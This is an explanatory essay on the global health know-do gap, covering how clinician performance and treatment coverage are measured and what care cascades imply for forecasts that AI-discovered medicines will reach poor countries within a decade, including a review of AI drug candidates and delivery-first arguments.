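# What the global health know-do gap predicts about the benefits of AI medical breakthroughs

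## What the know-do gap is and how it is measured

A medical treatment can be proven, cheap and decades old and still not reach many of the people who need it. Oral rehydration salts, a packet of sugar and salts stirred into water, can stop a child with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration, but many children with diarrhoea never get them. Tuberculosis drugs and childhood vaccines have similar histories. Global health researchers call this the know-do gap, the distance between what people know works and what clinicians and health systems do. *From Bangkok to Mexico* (Pang, Pablos-Mendez and IJsselmuiden, 2004) cited an estimate that existing low-cost measures such as vaccines, vitamin supplements and bednets could prevent two thirds of the 10.8 million child deaths in developing countries each year. Child deaths have fallen a long way since then, but the gap has not closed.

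This history bears on some forecasts that AI-discovered treatments will arrive in large numbers and spread widely and fast. An AI-discovered treatment is a drug, vaccine or other therapy whose target or design came mainly from an AI system. AI may well shorten the search for a molecule, but whether the resulting drug reaches a sick child depends on clinics, supply chains, prices and clinicians' habits, which is where older treatments have stalled. If AI-discovered treatments were delivered no better than older ones, how much of their benefit would people actually get, and how soon?

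### Two failures under one name

The term "know-do gap" covers two different failures. A nurse may know the right treatment and not give it, or a health system may not provide treatments that researchers have shown to work, so that the patient never sees a nurse or sees one who doesn't have the treatment in stock.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought the phrase "know-do gap" into wide use in the mid-2000s, mostly to describe failures of systems. Its *Bulletin* ran a special theme on the gap in October 2004. In that issue, Haines (2004) cited a review of 42 low-income countries in which breastfeeding to the age of 6–11 months reached about 90% of children and insecticide-treated materials reached 2%. Rich countries had a gap too. In British primary care, only around 40% of patients received treatment that followed the prescribing guidelines for four common conditions. WHO's *World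 Report on Knowledge for Better Health* (2004), published a month after the special theme, estimated that simple and cost-effective interventions could prevent half of the world's deaths. *Knowledge translation in global health* (Pablos-Mendez, Chunharas and colleagues, 2005) defined the know-do gap as the gap "between what is known and what gets done in practice".

WHO's favoured remedy was "knowledge translation", meaning better ways to gather evidence, share it and get it to decision-makers. WHO's *Bridging the “Know–Do” Gap* (2006), the report of a meeting in Geneva, divided the problem into a gap from research to policy and a gap from knowledge to action. It said early efforts had relied on journals, later ones on guidelines, and the newest on partnerships between researchers and officials. This approach makes sense if decision-makers lack evidence or cannot use it, but less sense if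 the person treating the patient already knows what to do, which is what economists working in Delhi were finding.

### Testing what clinicians know and watching what they do

Das and Hammer (2007), in *Money for nothing*, tested a sample of Delhi doctors on hypothetical cases and observed the same doctors in their practices a month later. The doctors did less than they knew they should. *The Quality of Medical Advice in Low-Income Countries* (Das, Hammer and Leonard 2008) brought together similar work from Tanzania, India, Indonesia and Paraguay. People who study quality of care now usually call this finding the "know-do gap."

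A vignette is a hypothetical case in which an interviewer describes or plays a patient, and the clinician says what they would ask, examine and prescribe. The interviewer reveals further details in stages. Vignettes are cheap, and they work for illnesses too rare for an observer to wait for. But they test knowledge, and their scores are a poor guide to practice because, as *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* points out, doctors do less for real patients than they say they would for imaginary ones.

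Researchers observe what clinicians do in practice by sending standardized patients, trained actors who visit unannounced. In the method described in *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019), the team recruits healthy local people and trains each for several weeks to portray a single case. The actor opens with a scripted sentence, such as one about a stubborn cough and some fever, and has fixed answers to the questions a good clinician would ask, along with an invented job, family and medical history. Soon after leaving the clinic, the actor completes a structured questionnaire on every question, examination, test and medicine. Audio recordings have shown that the actors remember accurately, and clinicians seldom spot them.

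The great advantage of standardised patients is that the researchers know what the "illness" is, because they designed it. An observer of a real consultation can see what the doctor prescribes but not whether the diagnosis was right. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, add that every clinician faces the same case, so attracting sicker people does not make a good hospital look bad. Clinicians who do not know they are being watched also have no reason to perform better than usual.

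The clinician's know-do gap is the share of clinicians who manage a case correctly in the vignette minus the share who manage the same case correctly when an actor presents it. For a textbook tuberculosis case, Daniels and colleagues report that the use of appropriate tests was 62 percentage points higher in vignettes than in practice in Delhi, and 47 points higher in China. The gap can also include treatment that clinicians know is unnecessary, since these clinicians gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they had said they would.

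The method has limits, some of which matter for the treatments that AI might produce. Nobody has yet validated the use of actors for the repeated visits that a chronic disease requires. Actors also cannot fake a broken leg or a pregnancy. They describe their symptoms more clearly than many sick people do, so the results may somewhat overstate how well clinicians perform.

For small children, researchers often resort to direct observation. Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, linked vignettes to 2,212 observed consultations by 852 health workers in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria, using data from 2013 to 2015. They found that 77% of health workers knew to give fluids for dehydration, but 51% of the children they diagnosed with it received fluids. The second figure is based on only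 108 children. Since the health workers could see the observer, their ordinary practice was probably worse.

The same study improves on simple subtraction by sorting consultations according to whether the health worker knew the treatment and whether the child got it. A child who missed out counts towards the know-do gap if the health worker knew what to do, and towards a knowledge gap otherwise. Averages can hide the know-do gap. In the Congo, 72% of health workers chose an antibiotic for pneumonia in the vignette, while 81% of the children diagnosed with pneumonia or a similar infection received one, so subtraction would suggest that there was no gap. Yet in 60% of the cases in which a child went without an antibiotic, the health worker had chosen one in the vignette. Lack of knowledge explained the other 40%, which was its highest share for any illness in any country in the study.

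Measured knowledge depends on how the interviewer asks. Congolese health workers picked treatments from a list read aloud, and 95% chose fluids for dehydration. Nigerian health workers had to name the treatment unprompted, and 64% did. Some of that difference may be real, since most of the Nigerian sample were community health workers and most of the Congolese sample were nurses, but prompting will tend to make the know-do gap look larger.

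### Measuring what a population receives

The average score of clinicians can differ from the average quality of care a population receives. Kwan and colleagues imagine a village with two doctors, one with a quality score of 0 and the other with a score of 100. The average doctor scores 50, but the average quality of care patients receive is 90 if nine in ten go to the better doctor and 10 if nine in ten go to the worse one. Neither average includes people who never see a doctor.

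The system-wide gap therefore needs a different measure, coverage, which WHO's *Health service delivery* (2010) defines as the proportion of people in need of an intervention who receive it. The figures come mainly from household surveys, especially the Demographic and Health Surveys and the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, two large international programmes. Interviewers visit a sample of homes, ask mothers about recent births and illnesses and the care that followed, and check children's vaccination cards. These surveys include people who never go to a clinic, but they measure the quality of care poorly, because a mother can report that her child got a medicine but may not know whether it was the right one at the right dose.

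Effective coverage, the stricter measure, is the share of people needing a treatment who receive it well enough to get the health gain. Researchers estimate it by supplementing household surveys with blood tests for antibodies or inspections of nearby clinics. *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* (Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 studies of maternal and child health that reported coverage before and after adjusting for quality. The adjustment lowered coverage by an average of 10 to 38 percentage points, depending on the intervention. This range is only a rough guide because the studies defined quality in many different ways, but the ordinary coverage figures that governments publish clearly overstate the benefit.

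Realized benefit is the health gain people get from a treatment as a share of the gain they would get if everyone who needed it received it properly. It can be lower than effective coverage when the sickest people miss out, because they would have gained the most.

### The cascade

Effective coverage can be low even when no single part of a health system has collapsed. The usual explanation goes back to Tanahashi, who in 1978 proposed measuring a health service as a series of stages. *Bottlenecks Analysis in the Intervention of Improving Maternal Health in Rural Areas* lists them: the service has to be available, within people's reach and means, acceptable to them, used, and effective. UNICEF, the United Nations' children's agency, has long evaluated maternal and newborn programmes this way. When the stages follow a patient from illness to cure, researchers call them a care cascade.

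In symbols, if $p_k$ is the share of people who pass step $k$ among those who passed the step before it, then

$$\text{effective coverage} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If 80% of children with diarrhoea reach a clinic, 80% of those find rehydration salts in stock, 80% of those are given them, 80% of those get the right amount and instructions, and 80% of those drink the solution properly at home, then only about 33% (0.8⁵) of children with diarrhoea would be treated properly.

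Perfecting one of the five steps raises the result only to 41%, while lifting all five to 90% raises it to 59%. A single very weak step limits the whole result. If only one clinic in ten has stock, effective coverage cannot exceed 10%, however good the other steps are. *Compounding, not adding* (Sriram, 2026) uses this arithmetic to explain why some maternal health programmes have raised the number of births in clinics much faster than survival: more women reach the ward, but the ward lacks blood or staff. Sriram picked the national cases because they were instructive, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it. The multiplication itself is not in doubt, and it applies however good the medicine is. A new drug that cures twice as many of those who take it, but passes through the same five steps, still reaches only a third of the patients.

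The formula works only if each share is a share of the people who passed the previous step. If five separate surveys each find that 80% of the whole population passes a given step, multiplying those figures can understate effective coverage, because the same families may fail every time. In the extreme case, where the same 80% pass all five steps, effective coverage is 80%. Failures tend to overlap in real populations, since a woman who is poor and lives far from a clinic often also has a badly equipped clinic.

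*Bottleneck analysis of maternal and newborn health services in hard-to-reach areas* provides a real example of a cascade, reporting the share of the target group at each stage of pregnancy care in remote parts of Bangladesh. The right-hand column shows each share divided by the one above it, assuming that the women at each stage had passed the previous one.

| Stage | Share of target group | Share of previous stage |
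|---|---|---|
| Service available | 75% | 75% |
| Lives within an hour's travel | 50.3% | 67% |
| Uses the service | 33.5% | 67% |
| Adequate coverage | 13.6% | 41% |
| Effective coverage | 0% | 0% |

A survey that measured only use would have reported coverage of about a third. The final figure was zero partly because the last standard was demanding, but most of the loss came before that standard was applied.

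### Late, slow or stuck

A cascade describes a single point in time, but for a new treatment the path over time also matters, and a country can fall short on three measures. Launch lag is the number of years between a product's first approval anywhere and its first regular supply in a given country. Speed of uptake is how fast coverage rises once supply begins. The coverage ceiling is the level at which coverage stops rising in practice. Three imaginary countries, all waiting for the same drug, show why it is useful to distinguish these measures. Years are counted from the first approval anywhere.

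| | Launch lag | Rise per year | Ceiling | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6 years | 10 points | 90% | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Country B | 2 years | 5 points | 90% | 15% | 40% | 90% |
| Country C | 2 years | 20 points | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In year 10 the three countries are indistinguishable. In year 5 Country C appears to be doing best, but by year 20 it is far behind. The remedies also differ. Country A needed earlier approval and supply, Country B needed money and staff to expand faster, and Country C has to find out at which step of the cascade it is losing people. Faster discovery starts all three timelines earlier but does not, by itself, change any number in the first three columns.

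Single figures for delay tend to blur these distinctions. *Barriers and facilitators of translating research evidence into public health policy*, a review of research on Zambia, repeats the common estimate that evidence can take up to 17 years to enter routine practice. That figure combines launch lag with speed of uptake and leaves out the patients whom routine practice never reaches.

Two commercial arrangements affect both the lag and the speed, mainly through price. A generic is a copy of a drug that another maker sells after the patent ends or under a licence. A voluntary licence is a patent holder's permission for other firms to make and sell its product, usually in listed countries. Other countries generally have to pay the patent holder's price or wait for the patent to run out.

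## The case that AI medicines will spread widely within a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, made the best-known optimistic forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He also thought 5 to 10 years was a reasonable time for "a good fraction (maybe 50%)" of AI-driven health benefits to reach even the poorest countries. Few other forecasters of AI cures have estimated how much of the benefit would be delivered or how soon.

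Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and stands to gain if people believe that AI will cure diseases. He also made the forecast conditional, saying that reaching poor countries would take "a huge effort in global health, philanthropy, political advocacy" and much else from both governments and AI companies.

### Why discovery might speed up

Both predictions start from "powerful AI", Amodei's term for AI that outperforms leading experts across most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He imagines it doing a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling people or robots how to run them.

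The figure of 50 to 100 years comes from a short calculation. He reckons that biology gets perhaps one major discovery a year, such as mRNA vaccines or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Very few researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. He infers that talent limits the pace, and that a huge supply of it could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. Ten times the pace for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress. He is open to a much faster pace over the whole period, even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments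 have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei argues that clinical trials, which seem the obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need very large studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks about a year is feasible for other drugs that are as effective. The statistics partly support him, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many patients. But a stronger effect does not shorten the wait for late side effects to appear.

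Experts have also tended to underestimate AI, which supports his case. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), which collected forecasts from 339 experts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026. But mathematical research doesn't require cell cultures or patients, so this is better evidence that powerful AI is near than that biology will advance ten times faster.

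### Why the treatments might spread

Among the ways AI could help poor countries, Amodei is "perhaps most optimistic" about the distribution of health treatments. Public health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. He expects AI to plan such campaigns better than people do, and thinks it could also run supply chains better. As an early donor to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, he learned that some health charities achieve far more than others, so better choices could save more lives on the same budget.

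The new treatments may also be easier to deliver. A one-dose malaria vaccine, or a gene drive that wipes out the mosquitoes that spread the disease, would remove steps from the care cascade. If 80% of people complete each step, a five-step treatment reaches 33% of those who need it, while a two-step treatment reaches 64%. This may be the best argument on the optimistic side, because it does not depend on fixing health systems first.

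Amodei also expects people to want the new medicines. Some may distrust them, but he observes that movements against technology have seldom stopped individuals from adopting things they find useful. Mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through markets, without charity. Ending diseases such as AIDS and malaria would make people more productive, so early health gains could help pay for later ones.

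Amodei's boldest reason is that medicines, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used". In a footnote to the claim, he thanks the writer Matthew Yglesias for suggesting it but gives no evidence. He is comparing medicine with technologies such as nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked but faced regulation and public fear. The claim is plausible as a comparison, because governments seldom ban a drug after approving it, and insurers or public health services in rich countries will usually buy it.

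The claim is much weaker for poor countries, and he does not rely on it there. Later in the essay he acknowledges that many existing treatments have not reached everyone, which is the system-wide know-do gap. He also says he is less confident that AI can overcome poverty and corruption than that it can invent things. The 50% figure therefore already allows for poor delivery, and the disagreement is over whether it allows enough.

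### What the forecast leaves open

Amodei does not make clear when the decade starts. He says his guesses about poor countries cover the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. On that reading, treatments have to be both discovered and delivered within the same decade, and a drug approved in year eight has two years to reach a village clinic. But he also describes 5 to 10 years as the time benefits need to "propagate", which could mean that the decade is counted separately for each treatment, from when it is discovered.

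Counting the decade from one date for all treatments, rather than from each treatment's approval, makes a large difference. Suppose regulators approve new treatments at an even rate over ten years, each treatment launches in a poor country two years after approval, and coverage there then rises in a straight line towards 100%. If the decade starts on the same date for all treatments, each one's coverage has to rise by about 17 percentage points a year for the average to reach 50% in year ten, because treatments approved in the last two years have reached nobody and the older ones must make up for them. If the decade starts at each treatment's approval, about 6 points a year is enough.

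The 50% is also ambiguous, because it could count treatments, people or health gain. Suppose five of ten equally valuable AI-discovered treatments reach a poor country, and each covers 40% of the people who need it. Half of the treatments have arrived, but the country gets only 20% of the possible benefit. If one of the ten, a malaria vaccine, instead accounted for half of the possible health gain, delivering it to everyone who needs it would meet the 50% target even if people with the other nine diseases got nothing.

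The most natural reading is that 50% refers to health gain, or realized benefit, and that the clock starts with powerful AI. The forecast then becomes a set of claims that people could check:

1. Within ten years of powerful AI, regulators approve treatments that prevent or cure most of the diseases Amodei lists, including nearly all infections and most cancers.
2. By then, most of these treatments are in regular supply in low-income countries, the World Bank's poorest group, which requires launch lags of a few years at most.
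3. Across all of the treatments together, realized benefit in those countries is about 50%.

The third claim sets a deadline ten years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei wrote that this could happen as early as 2026, which would put the deadline in 2036. A looser version of the claim would give each treatment ten years from its first approval in any country.

The forecast is harder to test because it assumes a huge effort. If delivery falls short, a supporter can reply that the effort never came. But a forecast of what patients will get also has to predict whether the effort will happen, since shortages of money and political will are among the things that have held back older treatments.

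### Technology and the fall in mortality

History supports the optimists better than the footnote does. Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years over the twentieth century, and several studies attribute much of this kind of gain to new technology.

In his classic 1975 paper, *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development*, the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against income per head for countries in the 1900s, 1930s and 1960s. In each period people in richer countries lived longer, but life expectancy at a given real income also rose from one period to the next. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the rest to factors that did not depend on a country's own income, such as vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and knowledge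 of how infections spread, which poor countries could import without first becoming rich.

Jamison, Murphy and Sandbu (2016), in *Why Has Under-5 Mortality Decreased at Such Different Rates in Different Countries?*, found something similar for children in 95 developing countries between 1970 and 2004. After they adjusted for social, economic and geographic differences, child mortality still fell by about 2.7% a year, which they call technical progress. At that pace, child mortality halves in roughly 25 years.

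The *Lancet* study *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that vaccines prevented about 154 million deaths in the 50 years after WHO began its Expanded Programme on Immunization in 1974. About 146 million of those deaths would have been among children under five, and vaccines accounted for about 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality. These figures depend on a simulation of a world without vaccination, but even half as many deaths prevented would be an enormous gain.

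This evidence is strong on the size of the benefit but weaker on its speed. Preston and Jamison's team both credited technology with whatever gains other causes did not explain, so their estimates also include the work of the nurses, campaigns and ministries that delivered it. Jamison's team found that the pace of technical progress varied widely between countries, although broadly the same vaccines and drugs existed for all of them. Saving the 154 million lives took half a century and a dedicated international programme. Amodei's forecast requires a similar process to happen several times faster, for many products at once.

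### What AI leaders forecast in 2025 and 2026

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, has been about as bold as Amodei. Asked in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he said this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so" (Business Today, *AI could kill all disease in just 10 years*, 2025). By February 2026 he was describing a rougher path, in which a golden era of discovery would follow a shakeout of 10 or 15 years (Lichtenberg, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, 2026).

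Amodei's predictions have become more definite. In September 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years. In November, as Anthropic began selling shares to the public, he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called this timetable impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness.

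Taken literally, the November claim goes well beyond the 2024 essay. Heart disease would be a relic only if people in poor countries had also stopped dying of it, which would require nearly complete delivery worldwide. The essay's forecast was that perhaps half of the benefits would reach the poorest countries. He probably means that the cures will exist, in which case the newer forecast adds confidence about discovery but nothing new about delivery.

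Curing diseases is part of Anthropic's plan for keeping up its growth, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. Yet three months before the sale, Amodei wrote that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and that what would win people over was "actually curing cancer". Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, also quotes a reply from an OpenAI employee, who pointed out that drug companies constantly produce advances but remain among the least trusted industries, and wrote that people would judge AI companies on prices and access too.

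In a more modest forecast, Diogo Rau, the chief information and digital officer of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, said that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030, according to Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*.

### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that even zasocitinib's status as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Companies use AI for different steps, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as AI-discovered.

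Rentosertib is a clearer example. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reported the first trial results from patients. The trial enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China and gave each a placebo or one of three dosing schedules (BiopharmaTrend, *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF*, 2025).

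The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Over 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

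A larger, phase 3 trial is now under way. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) dates its start to July 2026, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the first patient the drug. Phase 3 trials usually take one to four years, so approval before 2028 looks unlikely. This is considerably slower than the one-year path Amodei has in mind, although he was describing drugs with much larger effects.

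Other candidates have failed or are at an earlier stage. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind's protein research. When the company raised $5 billion in November 2026, it was still preparing to test its first drugs in people (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

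| Candidate | Disease | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3 trial under way |
| VRG50635 | ALS | Failed to advance beyond an early trial |
| Isomorphic Labs' own programmes | Cancer and immune diseases | Not yet in human trials |

AI-discovered drugs have done well in phase 1, the small first trials that mostly test safety. Deloitte's *The convergence of AI technologies and human expertise in pharma R&D* reports that 21 of 24 had passed by the end of 2023, against a historical average of 40–65%. But most drugs that fail do so later, when researchers find out whether they help patients. The FDA's typical figures, which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, are that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so a little over 6% pass all three. If only the phase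 1 rate rose, to 21 out of 24, about 8% would pass all three. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that sceptics expect the failure rate to stay at around 90%, because AI may do little to predict how differently people respond to a drug.

None of this refutes Amodei, whose timeline starts when powerful AI arrives. Companies designed the drugs now in trials years ago, with much weaker AI than exists today. The record so far is better evidence of how long testing takes than of what AI will be able to discover.

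### Which diseases the drugs would treat

The candidates furthest along would do little for the main causes of child death in poor countries. None of the drugs in the table is for malaria, tuberculosis, pneumonia or diarrhoea. By contrast, Constantin quotes a letter from Anthropic's founders to investors that lists "the major infectious diseases" among those that AI might cure.

Some AI research does address infections. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict which molecules kill bacteria. They used it to find halicin, which killed the tuberculosis bacterium in the laboratory and cleared other infections in mice. A compound at this stage is a long way from being a medicine, and the investors who fund expensive human trials usually need a market that can repay them.

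An optimist can fairly reply that the diseases of rich countries now affect poorer ones too. WHO estimates that more than three quarters of deaths from heart disease and stroke occur in low- and middle-income countries (all those below the World Bank's high-income line). A cheap pill that prevented heart attacks could save far more lives there than in the United States. Cancer drugs could also help many people there if doctors diagnose the cancer in time.

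For some of these drugs, diagnosis would be harder than distribution. Rentosertib is a pill, which is easy to ship and store, but doctors normally need a detailed CT scan and a specialist to identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the disease it treats. Even if Insilico gave the drug away, a country with few scanners would have trouble finding the patients who need it.

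## The case that delivery limits health more than discovery

People who put delivery first think much of medicine is in the same position as rentosertib, and that health in poor countries now depends less on new discoveries than on staff, supplies and money. In 1982 James Grant, the head of UNICEF, took up a version of this view that some public health experts had been promoting for years. They thought a few simple supplies, such as childhood vaccines and oral rehydration salts, could prevent about half of child deaths in the developing world, according to The New York Review of Books.

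Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Existing treatments could prevent many of the deaths that still occur.
2. They fail to do so mainly for want of money, staff, supplies and good practice, and not for want of science.
3. New treatments will meet the same obstacles.
4. Faster discovery will therefore bring a less than proportional gain in health.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because doubling the number of discoveries can double the lives saved even when delivery is poor. Suppose ten new treatments could each save 100,000 lives a year, but poor delivery means they save only a third of that. Together they would save about 330,000 lives a year. Twenty such treatments, delivered equally badly, would save about 670,000.

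The gain is less than proportional only if new treatments compete for something scarce, such as nurses' time or a health ministry's budget. If a country can introduce only ten new treatments in a decade, discovering twenty instead of ten adds no benefit until the next decade. This version of the argument gets stronger as AI improves, because easier discovery makes it more likely that delivery is the limit.

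### How many deaths existing tools could prevent

The best-known evidence for the first premise is a 2003 *Lancet* study by Jones, Steketee and colleagues, who asked how many child deaths the world could prevent with existing interventions. They studied the 42 countries where 90% of child deaths occurred in 2000, about 9.7 million deaths. After reviewing the evidence, they selected 23 interventions that low-income countries could feasibly deliver to nearly everyone, including bednets, measles vaccine and antibiotics for pneumonia.

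For each country, the researchers used each intervention's measured effect to calculate how many deaths it would prevent if its coverage rose to 99% (90% for exclusive breastfeeding). To avoid counting the same death twice, they applied each intervention only to the deaths that the others had not prevented. For example, if two interventions would each prevent half of the deaths from a disease on their own, together they would prevent 75%.

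| Cause of death | Deaths in 2000 | Share preventable with existing interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn disorders | 3.2 million | 55% |
| Diarrhoea | 2.1 million | 88% |
| Pneumonia | 2.1 million | 65% |
| Malaria | 0.9 million | 91% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.3 million | 48% |
| Measles | 0.1 million | 100% |
| Other causes | 0.9 million | 0% |
| All causes | 9.7 million | 63% |

The total came to about 6 million deaths a year, or 5.5 million (57%) if the researchers counted only interventions with strong evidence. Oral rehydration alone could have prevented about 1.5 million of these deaths, but its coverage was 20%. Jones and colleagues wanted research to continue but concluded that there was "no need to wait for new vaccines, new drugs, or new technology".

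The 63% is an ideal, since no large health system reaches 99% of people with every intervention. The calculation also largely assumes that every child covered gets the full effect, which is doubtful given the gap between coverage and effective coverage. For about half of the interventions, the researchers had no figures by country and used one coverage estimate for all 42, and some of the measured effects came from only a few studies. But they also left out measures that would have raised the total, such as longer intervals between births.

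Another weakness is that some of the "existing" tools were quite new. Insecticide-treated nets were still rare, the vaccine against Hib (a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis) had reached 1% of children, and zinc supplements had reached almost nobody. Interventions with coverage of 2% or less account for about a fifth of the preventable deaths, if one adds up what each could achieve alone and ignores overlaps. Some of the shortfall was therefore the early part of a slow rollout, and recent discoveries had helped to create it. Grant's experts thought that the tools of 1982 could prevent half of child deaths. Two decades later the estimated share was higher, partly because there were more tools.

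The study supports the second premise less strongly, because it measured how many children missed out but not why. Its results also leave plenty for scientists to do, because more than a third of the deaths could not have been prevented by anything on the list, and that share tends to grow as delivery improves.

### Comparing new technology with better use of the old

*Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact* (Leroy, Habicht and colleagues, 2007) compared discovery with delivery by sorting research grants on child mortality into those meant to create or improve a technology and those meant to find better ways of delivering it and getting people to use it. According to *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*, the grants came from the two largest non-profit funders of health research, the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates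 Foundation.

New technologies received 97% of the grants. Leroy and colleagues estimated that these technologies could reduce child deaths by 22%, a third of the reduction that full use of existing ones could achieve. That implies full use would prevent about two thirds of child deaths, close to the figure from Jones's team.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to discovery, because it sets new technologies against perfect use of existing ones, which no country has achieved. Better delivery would have to close about a third of the gap between current and perfect use to match the 22% from new technologies. More research on delivery might not achieve even that, since studying how to run a clinic does not pay for the nurses to staff it. The 97% is also a share of research grants only, and much of the total spending on child health goes to delivering care.

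The 22% estimate was for the research of 2007. Powerful AI could lead to research that prevents a much larger share of deaths, but not ten times larger, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

Panels of experts have also favoured research on delivery. From 2009, WHO asked them to rank research ideas for the five main causes of child death, and research on health policy and systems ranked highest, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*. But the experts were looking for ways to meet a United Nations goal for 2015, and few new drugs could have arrived by then, so discovery would look better with a longer deadline.

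### Staff, stuff, space, systems and support

Paul Farmer, a physician who co-founded the charity Partners In Health, summed up what good care requires as "staff, stuff, space, systems, and support". The middle column of the table follows the definitions in Partners In Health's *5 Words and Phrases That Drive PIH’s Work*. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical AI-discovered antibiotic for newborn sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

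| Element | Meaning | What the antibiotic would need |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Trained, qualified health workers | A nurse who recognizes sepsis in a newborn |
| Stuff | Tools and resources for care | The drug itself, syringes and fluids |
| Space | Safe, dignified places with enough capacity | A clean ward with a free cot |
| Systems | Organization of care, leadership and governance | Reordering before stock runs out, and referral of the sickest babies |
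| Support | Food, housing and transport | Bus fare for the mother, and food while she stays |

Discovery supplies part of one row of the table. Farmer's list explains why the steps of a care cascade fail, and it adds that a patient may be too poor to use even free treatment, a cause health planners easily overlook.

McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025) apply the list to AI in *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, a commentary in *BMC Global and Public Health*. They argue that even software that predicted sepsis perfectly would save few people in a hospital without reliable antibiotics, fluids and monitors. They also describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that did very well in early tests but struggled in Thai clinics because of poor lighting, unreliable internet, problems with training and patients' distrust.

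McCoy and colleagues were writing about AI tools for clinicians, so only some of their points apply to treatments discovered with AI. The need for an internet connection, for example, doesn't apply to a pill. They also warn that spending on AI can take money from basic care, which is a fair worry when a poor country's health ministry buys software. This matters less for drug discovery, where most of the money comes from companies and investors who would not otherwise have spent it on rural clinics. The need for trained staff and steady supplies applies fully to new treatments.

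Their central claim is that AI cannot work well or be ethical where health systems lack the basics. They offer no new data for this and accept that there is no single threshold of readiness. They do not oppose AI, but they want funders to match spending on technology with proportional investment in health systems, though they do not suggest a ratio. Farmer was optimistic about new treatments for HIV and tuberculosis and insisted that poor countries could provide excellent care. He meant his list to guide what to build and did not intend it as a reason to hold treatments back.

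### Absorptive capacity and the pace of organizations

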